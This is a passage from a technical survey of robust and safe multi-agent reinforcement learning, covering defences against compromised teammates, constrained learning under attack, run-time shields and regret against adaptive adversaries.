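Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL with $K = 4$ in four main environments: 2s3z, MMM (a ten-unit StarCraft battle), the foraging game and Spread (in which three agents must cover several landmarks). They compared it with EIR-MAPPO, plain MAPPO and two other robust methods. Gen-Maxmin trains against an attacker that controls its victim half the time, and RAP trains against a population of worst-case attackers. An oracle defender, trained separately against each attacker and told which one it faced, served as a rough upper limit.

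Each team faced the same ten attackers. Four came from BATPAL's training, three came from the training of the other robust methods, and three were new to every team. Of the new attackers, ACT tries only to minimise the team's reward, while DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to look normal.

In 2s3z, BATPAL won 72% of battles against ACT, compared with 35% for EIR-MAPPO, 0% for plain MAPPO and 75% for the oracle. The gap to the oracle was larger against DYN-1, where BATPAL won 52% and the oracle 83%. BATPAL won 98% of battles with no attacker, so its robustness barely reduced its win rate in that setting.

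The next table gives each method's worst result across the attackers. StarCraft figures are win rates and the others are normalised rewards. The last two battles are additional tests with seven attackers.

| Environment | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 2s3z | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| StarCraft MMM | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
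| Foraging | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Spread | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| StarCraft 1c3s5z | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.64 | – | – |
| StarCraft 11m | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.40 | – | – |

BATPAL has the best worst-case performance in every scenario except 11m, where EIR-MAPPO and RAP both do better. These figures are averaged across the possible compromised members, so they may hide one member whose compromise does much more damage. Every method also faced the same ten attackers, which makes the test easier than the one that defeated the Go defences, where a new attacker trained against each finished program.

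An attacker's severity against the reference team also poorly predicted how much it harmed the trained team. In 2s3z, BATPAL won 55% of battles against its second-level attacker and 70% against its fourth-level one.

Kazari and Dán then changed parts of the method. These are the win rates in 2s3z:

| Version | ACT | Gen-Maxmin's attacker | DYN-1 | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
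| Belief network removed | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| True case supplied in place of the belief | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Attackers trained without PPO's clipping | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Four fixed attackers in place of the levels | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |

Surprisingly, knowing the true severity level helps hardly more against ACT than having no belief at all. Kazari and Dán attribute this to the level describing how severe an attack is but not how the attacker behaves. A team that trains with the correct level presumably learns a response to the one attacker it met at that level, and this response fails against a new attacker with the same severity. An estimate based on observed behaviour can adjust. Spread is an exception, since the version with the true case did better there against DYN-1 than full BATPAL (0.78 versus 0.67).

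The number of levels can also matter a lot. In 2s3z, the win rate against ACT was 0.16 with three levels, 0.72 with four and 0.79 with five, but in MMM it hardly changed. Training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as with plain MAPPO, and slightly longer than with the other robust methods.

### Relying less on teammates

A team can also prepare without meeting any attacker in training. *Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a guard always goes where the radio tells it, and the four targets are equally likely, its action reveals two bits about what it heard. If it ignores the radio, the figure is zero. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduces MIR3, which trains a loyal team on the reward

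$$r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t),$$

where $I(h_t; a_t)$ is the mutual information between the members' histories and their joint action. A compromised member affects its teammates through what they observe, so a team that reacts less to its observations is harder to mislead.

The accompanying theorem shows that this objective is a lower bound on a measure of robustness. The measure adds the team's performance without an attack to its average performance over all possible sets of traitors, when each set does as much damage as it can. The theorem doesn't show how close the bound is, and $\lambda$ has to be chosen by experiment. On a StarCraft task, the best value was 0.0005. At higher values, the team stopped using its observations and failed with or without an attacker.

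The penalty also applies equally to all information. During training the radio is always right, while following the alarm stops only 62.5% of attacks. A guard limited to a little information will therefore get more reward by relying on the radio, so a bribed colleague can still mislead it.

MIR3 was tested on six StarCraft tasks, with a new attacker trained against each finished team. It was more robust than the methods that had trained with adversaries, although the comparison did not include EIR-MAPPO. It added 3% to 17% to the training time of the underlying algorithm. In a test with ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in a real two-metre arena, it earned 14% more reward than the best alternative. According to the paper, explicit training against the worst attacker may work better when a task has only one or a few possible threats.

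### Finding the compromised member

A more direct approach is to look for the member that behaves strangely and stop trusting it. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) does this for simulated traffic lights, with one agent per junction and a trained policy that lets neighbouring junctions exchange messages. After a run, the detector summarises each agent's behaviour as a graph of the situations it met, the actions it took and what followed. It adds statistics on how the agent weighted its neighbours' messages, then ranks the agents by how much each differs from the rest.

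The usual score for such a ranking is the AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent ranks above a randomly chosen loyal one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 100 junctions, 10% of them compromised, the detector scored 0.982 both when the compromised lights stuck to one phase and when they coordinated on the same phase. At that score, one or two of the 90 loyal agents rank above a compromised agent on average. With 25 junctions and attackers that inverted the reported queues, the detector scored 0.843, which puts three or four loyal agents above a compromised one on average, although only two or three agents were compromised.

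Murimi told the detector what fraction of agents was compromised, and left choosing a threshold for real use to future work. The attackers followed fixed rules and did not try to avoid detection, unlike DYN-2. Cutting a flagged junction's communication links is only a partial remedy, because the junction still controls its own lights.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, avoid a yes-or-no verdict. They argue that a receiver cannot judge accurately whether to trust a message completely, since a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know. Their agents give each message a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1 and choose actions from the total

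$$v = f_{\text{own}}(h) + \sum_j w_j\, f_{\text{msg}}(o, m_j),$$

where $f_{\text{own}}$ scores each action using the agent's own history $h$, and $f_{\text{msg}}$ scores it using message $m_j$ and the current observation $o$. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its total score.

Suppose a guard's own observations favour door A by 1 and a message favours door B by 3. The guard goes to B with probability 0.88 if it gives the message full weight, but 0.40 if it gives the message a weight of 0.2. A separate network learns these weights from a mixture of genuine and falsified messages. In three tasks that depend on communication, this method did better than existing ones under four kinds of attack. The attackers could alter only messages, so the method does not protect against a teammate that sends honest reports and then opens the door.

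### Larger conspiracies and clean records

BATPAL can handle several traitors by treating them as one compound agent, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. A team of ten has 120 groups of three. Kazari and Dán trained a team for MMM on groups of three and tested it against ACT. With two members compromised, it won 32% of battles, compared with 24% for RAP and 6% for Gen-Maxmin. With three compromised, all three methods lost every battle. BATPAL and EIR-MAPPO both keep types fixed during an episode, so neither model covers a member that turns hostile halfway through.

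A team may not need to identify its compromised members. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a central controller that learns while an unknown, fixed group of members overrides its orders. The controller sees the state, its own orders and the reward, but not what the compromised members did. If those members hear each order before they act, randomising cannot surprise them, and a deterministic policy is enough to achieve the best worst-case result. Otherwise, the controller may have to randomise.

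Sun and Wang measure *security regret*, the total over all episodes of the gap between the best achievable worst-case return and the worst-case return of the policy in use. With $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ joint actions, their algorithm keeps its expected value below a quantity of order

$$H^2 S \sqrt{AT} + \mathbb{E}[D_T],$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term grows more slowly than $T$, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero, although $A$ is already about ten million for ten members with five actions each. The algorithm also relies on an optimisation step for which they give no efficient method. The second term, $D_T$, measures how far the traitors have held back from doing their worst.

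No algorithm can remove $D_T$ in general. Suppose a controller chooses between two patrol plans every night, and a bribed guard could ruin only one of them. If the guard never acts, both plans succeed every time, so the record is the same whichever plan is vulnerable. Whatever rule the controller uses, in at least one of the two cases it will choose the vulnerable plan on at least half the nights, on average. This holds even if the controller knows which guard took the bribe.

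## Keeping harm within limits during training and operation

A team that cannot identify its compromised members, or tell whether it has any, can still limit the harm they can do. During training, the designer can set a limit on safety cost, so that the defender looks for the highest reward among policies that stay within it. The designer can also add a shield, a run-time check that blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state.

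### Why one multiplier is not enough

A *constrained Markov game* has a safety cost $C$ with a limit $d$ alongside the reward. Against an attacker, the defender has to solve

$$\min_{\pi^{\text{def}}} \max_{\pi^{\text{att}}} L(\pi^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\pi^{\text{att}}} C(\pi^{\text{def}}, \pi^{\text{att}}) \le d.$$

When there is no attacker, the standard approach is the *Lagrangian* method, which weights the cost by a multiplier $\lambda$. The defender minimises $L + \lambda(C - d)$. The training algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. In an ordinary MDP, if at least one policy stays strictly below the limit, the right $\lambda$ leads to the best policy within the limit.

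Ganguly and colleagues point out that the obvious way to add an attacker, letting it maximise the same sum, conflates the attacker that is worst for reward with the one that is worst for safety.

The problem appears in the example of two doors without an alarm, where the guard watches door B with probability $q$ and door A otherwise. A break-in causes a loss of 1 at A and 2 at B. Suppose a break-in at A also exposes confidential records, which counts as a safety cost of 1, and the expected safety cost must not exceed 0.4. An intruder who always picks A gets in with probability $q$, so the guard must keep $q$ at or below 0.4. The best choice is $q = 0.4$, which gives a worst-case loss of 1.2 when the intruder always picks B.

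Training with one multiplier and one intruder instead settles at $\lambda \approx 0.16$, with the guard at B 63% of the time and the intruder at A 63% of the time. The intruder then breaks in at A on $0.63 \times 0.63$, or 40%, of nights. This puts the measured cost exactly at the limit, so the multiplier stops rising. But an intruder who cares only about the records will pick A every night and get in on 63% of them. The average safety cost was lower in training because the intruder spent its other nights at B, where it could do more damage to the reward.

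Ganguly and colleagues replace the adjustable price with a large fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

$$\min_{\pi^{\text{def}}} \max_{\pi^{\text{att}}} \left[ L + \lambda \max(C - d,\ 0) \right].$$

They call this a *rectified* penalty. At the doors, $\lambda = 30$ gives $q = 0.424$ and $\lambda = 100$ gives $q = 0.408$, so a larger penalty brings the guard closer to the limit but never reaches it. An ordinary penalty with a weight of 30 would also penalize the guard for harm within the limit, which would push $q$ down to 0.06 and raise the worst-case loss to 1.88.

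### Learning under the rectified penalty

The algorithm that Ganguly and colleagues build on this penalty, RHC-UCRL, also has to learn how the world responds to both players' actions. For each state and pair of actions, it keeps a range of plausible next states, which narrows as data comes in. Every episode has three steps:

1. Choose the defender's policy against a worst-case attacker, assuming that the world's response falls at the end of the range that favours the defender.
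2. Choose an attacker policy against that defender, assuming that the response falls at the other end.
3. Play the two policies and update the ranges.

The optimism in step 1 makes the defender try actions it knows little about, and the pessimism in step 2 directs the attacker to places where those actions might be dangerous.

The guarantees concern two totals over $T$ episodes: robust regret, which measures the same shortfall in worst-case return as security regret, and the violation $V_T$, the total excess safety cost. Ignoring factors that depend on the reward, cost and penalty, both are at most of order

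$$\beta_T^H M^H H^{1.5} \sqrt{T\, \Gamma_T},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $M$ depends on how smoothly the world and the policies behave, $\beta_T$ scales the ranges, and $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the world is to learn. If $\beta_T^H\sqrt{\Gamma_T}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound can still be enormous, since with $M = 2$ and 20 steps the factor $M^H$ is already over a million.

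Total regret uses the worst attacker for each policy, whereas total violation uses the one the algorithm actually played. If step 2 finds a weak attacker, the recorded violation will be low even though a stronger attacker could do more harm.

Ganguly and colleagues tested RHC-UCRL on two standard control tasks in which an attacker disturbs the motion. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the safety cost is the cart's distance from the centre. RHC-UCRL came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes while staying below the cost limit of 30. A version without the constraint earned slightly less and stayed above the limit from about episode 1,000. In Pendulum, the unconstrained version earned more reward but was over the limit throughout the evaluation. These experiments show that a constraint helps, but they did not include a method with one multiplier,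 so they do not test whether the rectified penalty is the better way to impose it.

Both players also see the full state, so RHC-UCRL does not apply to a guard who cannot see the intruder.

### Constraints under partial observation

In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has a partial view but faces no attacker. One multiplier is enough in this setting, because an attacker could act one way to raise cost and another way to lower reward, but the environment does not. The best policy may depend on the whole history, which makes memory the difficulty, so they use only the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations as the state.

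This works if old information fades. Suppose two agents with different pasts take the same action and receive the same observation. The distance between their beliefs must shrink by a factor of at least $1-\kappa$, for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Under this condition, the reward and cost that the window model predicts for a policy are each within

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

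of the true values. A designer can therefore train to the stricter limit $d - \delta(l)$, and any policy that meets it in the window model will meet $d$ in reality. The price is the size of the model. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, reducing $\delta(l)$ below 0.1 takes a window of 11 actions. If the agent has four actions and five possible observations, there are about $10^{15}$ such windows.

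Zaccaria and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds of training, the average shortfall in reward and the average excess cost both fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, down to a floor that depends on $\delta(l)$ and on estimation errors. These are averages over all the policies tried during training, so the last policy could be worse. Safe policies can also offset unsafe ones in the average excess cost, but not in $V_T$.

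The method was tested on a seven-by-seven grid in which the agent must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe cells. The agent receives only a noisy label such as "edge" or "near-hazard" instead of its position. The limit on discounted safety cost was 0.692. The first three rows below come from planning with a known model, and the others are averages over 10,000 rounds of learning.

| Policy | View | Reward | Safety cost |
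|---|---|---|---|
| Planned with the limit | Full | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Planned without the limit | Partial | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Planned with the limit | Partial | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Learned with the limit, 4-action window | Partial | 3.329 | 0.929 |
| Learned with the limit, 2-action window | Partial | 2.750 | 1.023 |
| Learned with the limit, latest observation only | Partial | 1.599 | 1.374 |

With a partial view, imposing the limit lowers the planned reward by 0.47. With the limit in place, going from a full view of the state to a partial one lowers it by 0.74, so in this grid the partial view reduces reward more than the limit does. Even with the longest window, the learned policies exceeded the limit by about a third on average. In these runs Zaccaria and colleagues trained to the original limit, because tightening it by $\delta(l)$ requires knowing $\kappa$.

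An attacker could violate the assumption that old information becomes less useful over time. Suppose the guard sees an intruder enter one of two storerooms, and the intruder then stays quiet. No matter how long the silence lasts, the sighting is still the only evidence of which storeroom the intruder entered, and a guard who remembers only the last few minutes will eventually forget it.

### A driver trained with constraints and an attacker

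*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines constraints, an attacker and partial observation, but provides no guarantee. Its method, IGCARL, trains a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic. The car observes its own speed, its heading and the six nearest vehicles. An attacker can change each number in this observation by up to $\varepsilon$.

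The attacker's reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so the game is not zero-sum and the attacker gains nothing from just making the car slow. It first picks a target acceleration for the car, then searches for a small change to the observation that makes the car choose that acceleration. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker over whole episodes, so the attacker can prepare a collision several steps ahead.

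The driver has two constraints, each with its own multiplier. The first limits how dangerous the driver's actions are when the observations are true, measured by the attacker's estimate of future collisions. The second limits how much a false observation may change the driver's action. Neither constraint directly limits the collision rate under attack.

The table gives the percentage of turns completed without a collision. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and SAC-Lag adds a safety constraint but no attacker. DARRL, an earlier method, trains against an attacker that plans only one step at a time.

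| Method | No attack | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| SAC-Lag | 100 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

IGCARL outperforms DARRL by 19 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which Fan and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 27.9%. With no attack, IGCARL is only slightly slower than SAC-Lag, averaging 12.57 metres per second compared with 13.12.

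Both robust drivers do better at an attack budget of 0.05 than at 0.03. This should not happen against a best-responding attacker, because every false observation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05. Unless the two columns come from separately trained drivers, the attack at 0.05 was not the strongest available, and the 87.2% result overstates IGCARL's safety at that budget.

SAC-Lag met its constraint and never crashed in honest conditions, but at 0.03 it did worse than the unconstrained version.

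### Attacking teams that met their limits

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found the same weakness in teams. Their MinMax Attack falsifies the observations of a few agents in a team trained under safety limits. The attacker knows the team's policies and critics, and tries to raise the safety cost without lowering the reward, so that anyone monitoring only the reward won't notice the attack.

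Loyal members may compensate when a teammate acts dangerously, so the attack accounts for this. It first searches for the joint action of the compromised members that the critic scores highest after the loyal members have made the best small correction they can. It then searches for false observations, within a budget $\varepsilon$, that lead the compromised members to choose that joint action. One version, MinMax-C, uses the critic for safety cost, and another, MinMax-R, uses the one for reward.

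The main experiment used a simulated manipulation task with six agents and $\varepsilon = 0.06$. The table shows reward and safety cost for four constrained training methods, both with no attack and with three agents receiving either random noise or observations from MinMax-C.

| Training method | No attack: reward | No attack: cost | Noise: reward | Noise: cost | MinMax-C: reward | MinMax-C: cost |
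|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 66.1 | 497.4 | 128.8 | 537.6 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 0.0 | 597.4 | 0.0 | 626.6 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 7.2 | 609.7 | 8.1 | 634.9 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 26.9 | 501.9 | 46.9 | 552.4 | 46.8 |

The MAPPO-Lag team had no safety cost in clean conditions or under random noise, but under attack its cost rose to 21.4 and its reward rose slightly. Reward and harm can rise together because a safety limit often prevents a team from taking actions that would earn more reward. The MinMax-R attack exploits this by pushing the team towards higher reward, and it raised HASAC-Lag's cost to 50.1 and its reward to 586.4.

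MinMax-C's advantage over simpler attacks is less clear. Random noise did about as much harm to MACPO and HASAC-Lag, although it also lowered their rewards. An existing attack that uses the cost critic but does not account for loyal members' corrections raised MAPPO-Lag's cost to 18.6, compared with 21.4 under MinMax-C, and the spread around each figure was more than 9.

Zhu and colleagues also bound the extra safety cost from attacking $m$ agents for one step:

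$$2m^2 \varepsilon\, L_{\max}\, c_{\text{ind}} \left( p_{\text{unsafe}}(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right).$$

Here $L_{\max}$ measures how strongly the agents' actions respond to changes in their observations, $c_{\text{ind}}$ is an upper limit on one agent's influence on the cost, and $p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)$ is the highest probability that any joint action leads directly to an unsafe state. The bound grows with the square of the number of compromised agents and linearly with the size of the perturbation. Over a whole episode, the bound has an additional term that grows with $m^3\varepsilon^2$, because the attacks also push the team into states it would otherwise rarely visit.

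This is an upper limit, and the measured harm can grow more slowly. MinMax-C raised WCMASAC's cost above its clean level by 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1 with one, two and three compromised agents, which is closer to linear than quadratic growth. Larger perturbations also did not always do more harm.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety rules may themselves create the weakness, by making agents rely on each other and behave more predictably. The comparison cannot show whether unconstrained teams would have fared better, because all four teams had trained with constraints. It does show that staying within a limit during clean training does not ensure that a team will do so on observations it did not train on. For the limit to hold under attack, the team has to train under the constraint with the attacker present, or something has to check its actions during operation.

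### Shields and the set of possible states

A shield needs to know which actions are dangerous, and the danger may depend on an intruder nobody can see. A belief would require an assumed attacker policy, so the shield instead tracks the set $K$ of states that are still possible. After the defender takes action $a^{\text{def}}$ and observes $o$, the new set is

$$K' = \{\, s' : T(o, s' \mid s, a^{\text{def}}, a^{\text{att}}) > 0 \ \text{for some } s \in K \text{ and some } a^{\text{att}} \,\}.$$

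The attacker's policy does not appear in this formula. Any move the model allows counts as possible, however unlikely.

Finding the safe actions then means solving a *safety game*, which the defender wins by never entering an unsafe state. The solver starts with every set that contains only safe states. It deletes a set if every defender action could lead, through some attacker move and observation, to a set that is not among those remaining, and it repeats this until there are no more sets to delete. The shield allows an action only if every set that could follow is one of the remaining sets.

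For example, a robot works in a corridor with a lockable shelter at cell 0. A camera last detected an intruder at cell 7, with the robot somewhere between the intruder and the shelter. Each can move at most one cell per step, and the robot must never share a cell with the intruder. The robot learns nothing about the intruder's position from a step without a sighting.

After $k$ unseen steps, the intruder could be as close to the shelter as cell $7-k$. The robot may therefore occupy cell $c$ only if $c \le 6-k$.

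| Steps since the sighting | Possible cells for the intruder | Highest cell allowed for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 to 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 to 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 to 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 to 13 | 0 (shelter, which the robot locks on entering) |
| A new sighting at cell 9 | 9 | 8 |

The limit falls by one cell a step, and the robot can retreat just as fast, so a robot within the limit can always stay within it until it reaches the shelter. Two steps after the sighting, a robot at cell 3 may stay or retreat, but the shield blocks a move to cell 4 because the next limit could be 3. If a camera then sees the intruder at cell 9, the limit rises to 8 and the robot can go back to work.

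This certainty can keep the robot from doing its job. Suppose the job is at cell 5 and the intruder never leaves cell 7. If a camera reports the intruder's position at every step, the robot can stay at cell 5 all the time. If reports come every second step, it can be there only half the time, because it has to be back at cell 4 before each report in case the intruder has moved to cell 5. If they come every third step, the robot can never return to cell 5 once it has left, so all work there stops.

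Robots in a team can each apply the corridor rule separately if the shelter has room for all of them. If it holds only one, two separate shields could send two robots there at once, so the designer has to assign the shelter or build another. A compromised robot might also lock itself in and leave the others outside, so a loyal robot's shield should treat any teammate that might be compromised as part of the attacker.

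### Finding a short summary automatically

The number of possible sets doubles with each added state, so a corridor of 20 cells has over a million sets of possible positions for the intruder. But the robot needs only one number, the current limit. It subtracts 1 from the limit after each step without a sighting and resets the limit to $p-1$ after a sighting at cell $p$.

*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) presents Verena, a tool that finds such summaries automatically, even when positions and actions are continuous. In the paper's main example, a robot moves one unit to the right each step towards a wall at position 7. The wall has gaps at heights 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. The robot starts at an unknown height between 0 and 6. It gets a single height reading, at position 1, which is either exactly 1 too high or exactly 1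 too low, with no indication of which.

The robot can still get through safely without knowing its true height. It stores the reading as $w$ and adds each of its vertical moves to $w$, so its true height is always $w-1$ or $w+1$. If it steers $w$ to a value between 1 and 2, $w-1$ falls in the lower gap and $w+1$ in the upper gap.

Verena finds this strategy in two phases:

1. It works out the sets of possible states after every history of up to $h$ steps. Many of these sets have the same formula with different constants, such as "height is $1.5-1$ or $1.5+1$" and "height is $2.5-1$ or $2.5+1$". Verena replaces the constants with memory variables.
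2. It solves a game whose states are the values of those variables. The controller picks an action, the environment produces any observation that is possible, and the controller picks a new memory value that covers every state the world could now be in.

If phase 2 finds no winning strategy, Verena increases $h$ and tries again. When it finds one, it can justify the strategy with three conditions, which Pan and colleagues prove are sufficient for safety. The initial memory value must cover every possible starting state. Every state covered by a winning memory value must be safe. After the chosen action and any response from the environment, the updated value must cover the new state and still be winning. The corridor rule meets all three conditions when its memory is taken to mean "the intruder is beyond the limit and the robot is not".

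Pan and colleagues tested Verena on 30 problems with continuous states and actions, involving drones, robot navigation, a planetary lander and network congestion. It solved 29 of them within the five-minute limit, with a median time of 15.6 seconds and a maximum of 218.4. Ten of the 30 problems had no safe strategy. Proving this is also useful, because the designer then knows to add a sensor or change the task instead of training for longer.

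Small details of what the controller sees can change what it has to remember. In one congestion problem, a sender gradually raises its sending rate to find the capacity of a link. If it learns about losses immediately, it only needs to store a lower and an upper bound on the capacity, but if it learns about them one step late, it also has to store the last rate it tried.

This is why a fixed window of recent observations is a poor substitute. In the corridor, a robot that remembers only the last three observations loses track of when the last sighting was. On 45 problems, including 15 with a finite list of actions, the full version of Verena solved 44. A version that remembered only the latest observation solved 22, and versions that remembered the last two or three each solved 27. A version that kept memory variables but discarded their link to the hidden state solved only 6.

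Pan and colleagues' method needs a complete model written in linear arithmetic, and its search may never finish because the general problem is undecidable. Verena also produces whole controllers, whereas a shield supervises a policy obtained separately. The same winning memory values could serve as a shield that allows the learned policy any action after which the memory is sure to remain winning.

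### A safety filter learned from an adversary

If the designer can't write down such a model, they can try to learn the check from experience. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) proposed a way to do this called AdvEx-RL. The method first trains an adversary, a policy that controls the agent and is trained to cause as many safety violations as possible. This adversary's critic, $Q^{\text{adv}}(s, a)$, estimates the harm that will follow action $a$ in state $s$. The method then trains a safety policy to behave as differently from the adversary as possible while moving toward states with low estimated harm.

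During operation, the agent normally follows its task policy. If that policy picks an action with $Q^{\text{adv}}(s,a)$ above a threshold, the filter replaces it with the safety policy's action. The designer chooses the threshold by testing different values in each environment.

The supporting proof assumes that the adversary has become optimal and that every state has at least one safe action. The second assumption fails in the corridor if the robot is too far from the shelter when the intruder appears. The critic also estimates what would happen if the agent itself went on to cause as much harm as it could, which is different from what the shield checks. A robot trying to get caught could do so from any cell outside the shelter, so the estimate can distinguish these cells mainly by how soon the harm would occur.

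Rahman and colleagues report an average safety score of over 75% when conditions varied ten times more than usual. An episode's score is the share of its maximum length that passes before a violation, so an average of 75% could mean that every episode ended in a violation three quarters of the way through. They also describe a side effect in which the task policy moves the agent into danger, the safety policy moves it back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. This loop does keep an expensive robot safe until an operator arrives.

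AdvEx-RL works with a single agent that sees the state. If an intruder were hidden, the critic would have to estimate harm from the agent's history, and the estimate would again depend on which intruders the agent met in training.

### Comparing limits and shields

The table compares the methods. The figures for lost reward come from different tasks, so each one shows how much reward a method lost in its own setting.

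| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHC-UCRL | Average violation shrinks towards zero against the attackers played | Full view of the state, smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated learned model | None in CartPole, some in Pendulum |
| Constrained learning with windows | Average cost approaches the limit, up to an error floor, with no attacker | Old information that fades | 12% in the grid, comparing planned policies |
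| IGCARL | Nothing proved | A simulator and a trained attacker | About 4% of speed compared with SAC-Lag |
| Shield on sets of possible states | No unsafe state, for every attacker in the model | A complete list of possible moves and observations | From none to all of the work at cell 5 |
| AdvEx-RL | Less risk, if the adversary is optimal and a safe action always exists | A simulator that records violations | Possible deadlock |

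A shield is of no use where some risk is unavoidable. At the two doors, an intruder can defeat either choice of door, so the guard has no winning strategy in the safety game and has to randomise to keep the expected loss down. Constraints suit harm that the defender can reduce but not rule out. A defender can also use both, with a shield to prevent contact with the intruder and a constraint to limit smaller harms such as lost stock. The policy should then be trained with the shield on, so that it learns what happens when the shield replaces its actions.

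The shield's guarantee depends on its model being correct. If a camera can be wrong by two cells, a sighting at cell 9 should reset the limit to 6 instead of 8. If the intruder can move two cells a step, the robot has to start back sooner because the intruder gains on it during the retreat. The correct limit $k$ steps after a sighting at cell 7 is then $3-k$. Three steps after that sighting, a shield that assumes one cell a step will still allow the robot at cell 3, although the intruder could be at cell 1. The robot can check the speed assumption during operation. A reliable sighting at cell 10 two steps after the one at cell 7 would disprove it, since an intruder moving one cell a step could have reached cell 9 at most.

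## Learning while the attacker adapts

A defender can also keep learning while in use, as Shen and How's defenders did for a few episodes against each new opponent. An attacker who is watching will react to each change of policy, so the defender's losses depend partly on its own past behaviour, which the usual way of scoring a learner doesn't account for.

### Two kinds of regret

Suppose the guard chooses every night between strict checks at the gate and lax ones. Strict checks annoy visitors and never catch anyone, but they scare the intruder away the next night. The intruder strikes unless the guard was strict the night before. The guard's losses are:

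| | Attack tonight | No attack tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Strict | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Being strict costs 0.1 tonight and saves 0.7 tomorrow.

Let $\ell_t(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)$ be the expected loss in episode $t$, which depends on all the policies so far because the attacker reacts to them. *External regret* compares the defender with the best fixed policy, on the assumption that the attacks would have been the same:

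$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t) - \min_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_{t-1}, \pi).$$

*Policy regret* compares it with what would have happened if the defender had used the fixed policy from the start:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t) - \min_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi, \dots, \pi).$$

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced the second definition in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They point out that the first describes an impossible situation, in which the attacker reacts to what the defender did while the defender does something else.

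A guard who is always lax suffers an attack every night and loses 0.8 each time. With strict checks on those same nights, the guard would have lost 0.9 each time, so the external regret is zero. But a guard who is always strict loses 0.9 on the first night and 0.2 on every later one, so the lax guard's policy regret is 0.6 a night after the first. Over 100 nights, the lax guard loses 80 and the strict guard loses 20.7.

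In this game external regret is exactly 0.1 times the number of strict nights. An algorithm that keeps it low therefore learns to be lax almost every night, but low policy regret requires being strict almost every night. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves with a different game that the two goals can be incompatible. It also shows that the conflict disappears if both players use *stable* learning algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if the last few rounds have little effect on what it does next. The intruder at the gate isn't stable, because one strict night changes its behaviour completely.

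### Attackers no one can learn against

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm achieves low policy regret against every attacker with unlimited memory. Any algorithm makes a given choice in the first episode with some probability $p$. An attacker can cause a loss of 1 in every later episode if the defender made that choice, and no loss otherwise. The defender's expected loss is then $p(T-1)$, whereas always making another choice would have led to no loss. With two choices, one has a probability of at least 1/2, so an attacker who punishes that choice causes policy regret of at least $(T-1)/2$. External regret is zero, because the defender's choices after the first episode don't affect its losses.

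If the attacker remembers only a limited number of episodes, the defender can hold each choice for a block of episodes and learn from the block averages. With ten-night blocks at the gate, the average loss is 0.27 in a strict block that follows a lax one, and 0.73 in a lax block that follows a strict one. These averages show the benefit of strictness, which the nightly comparison did not show. With a fixed number of actions, this method has policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

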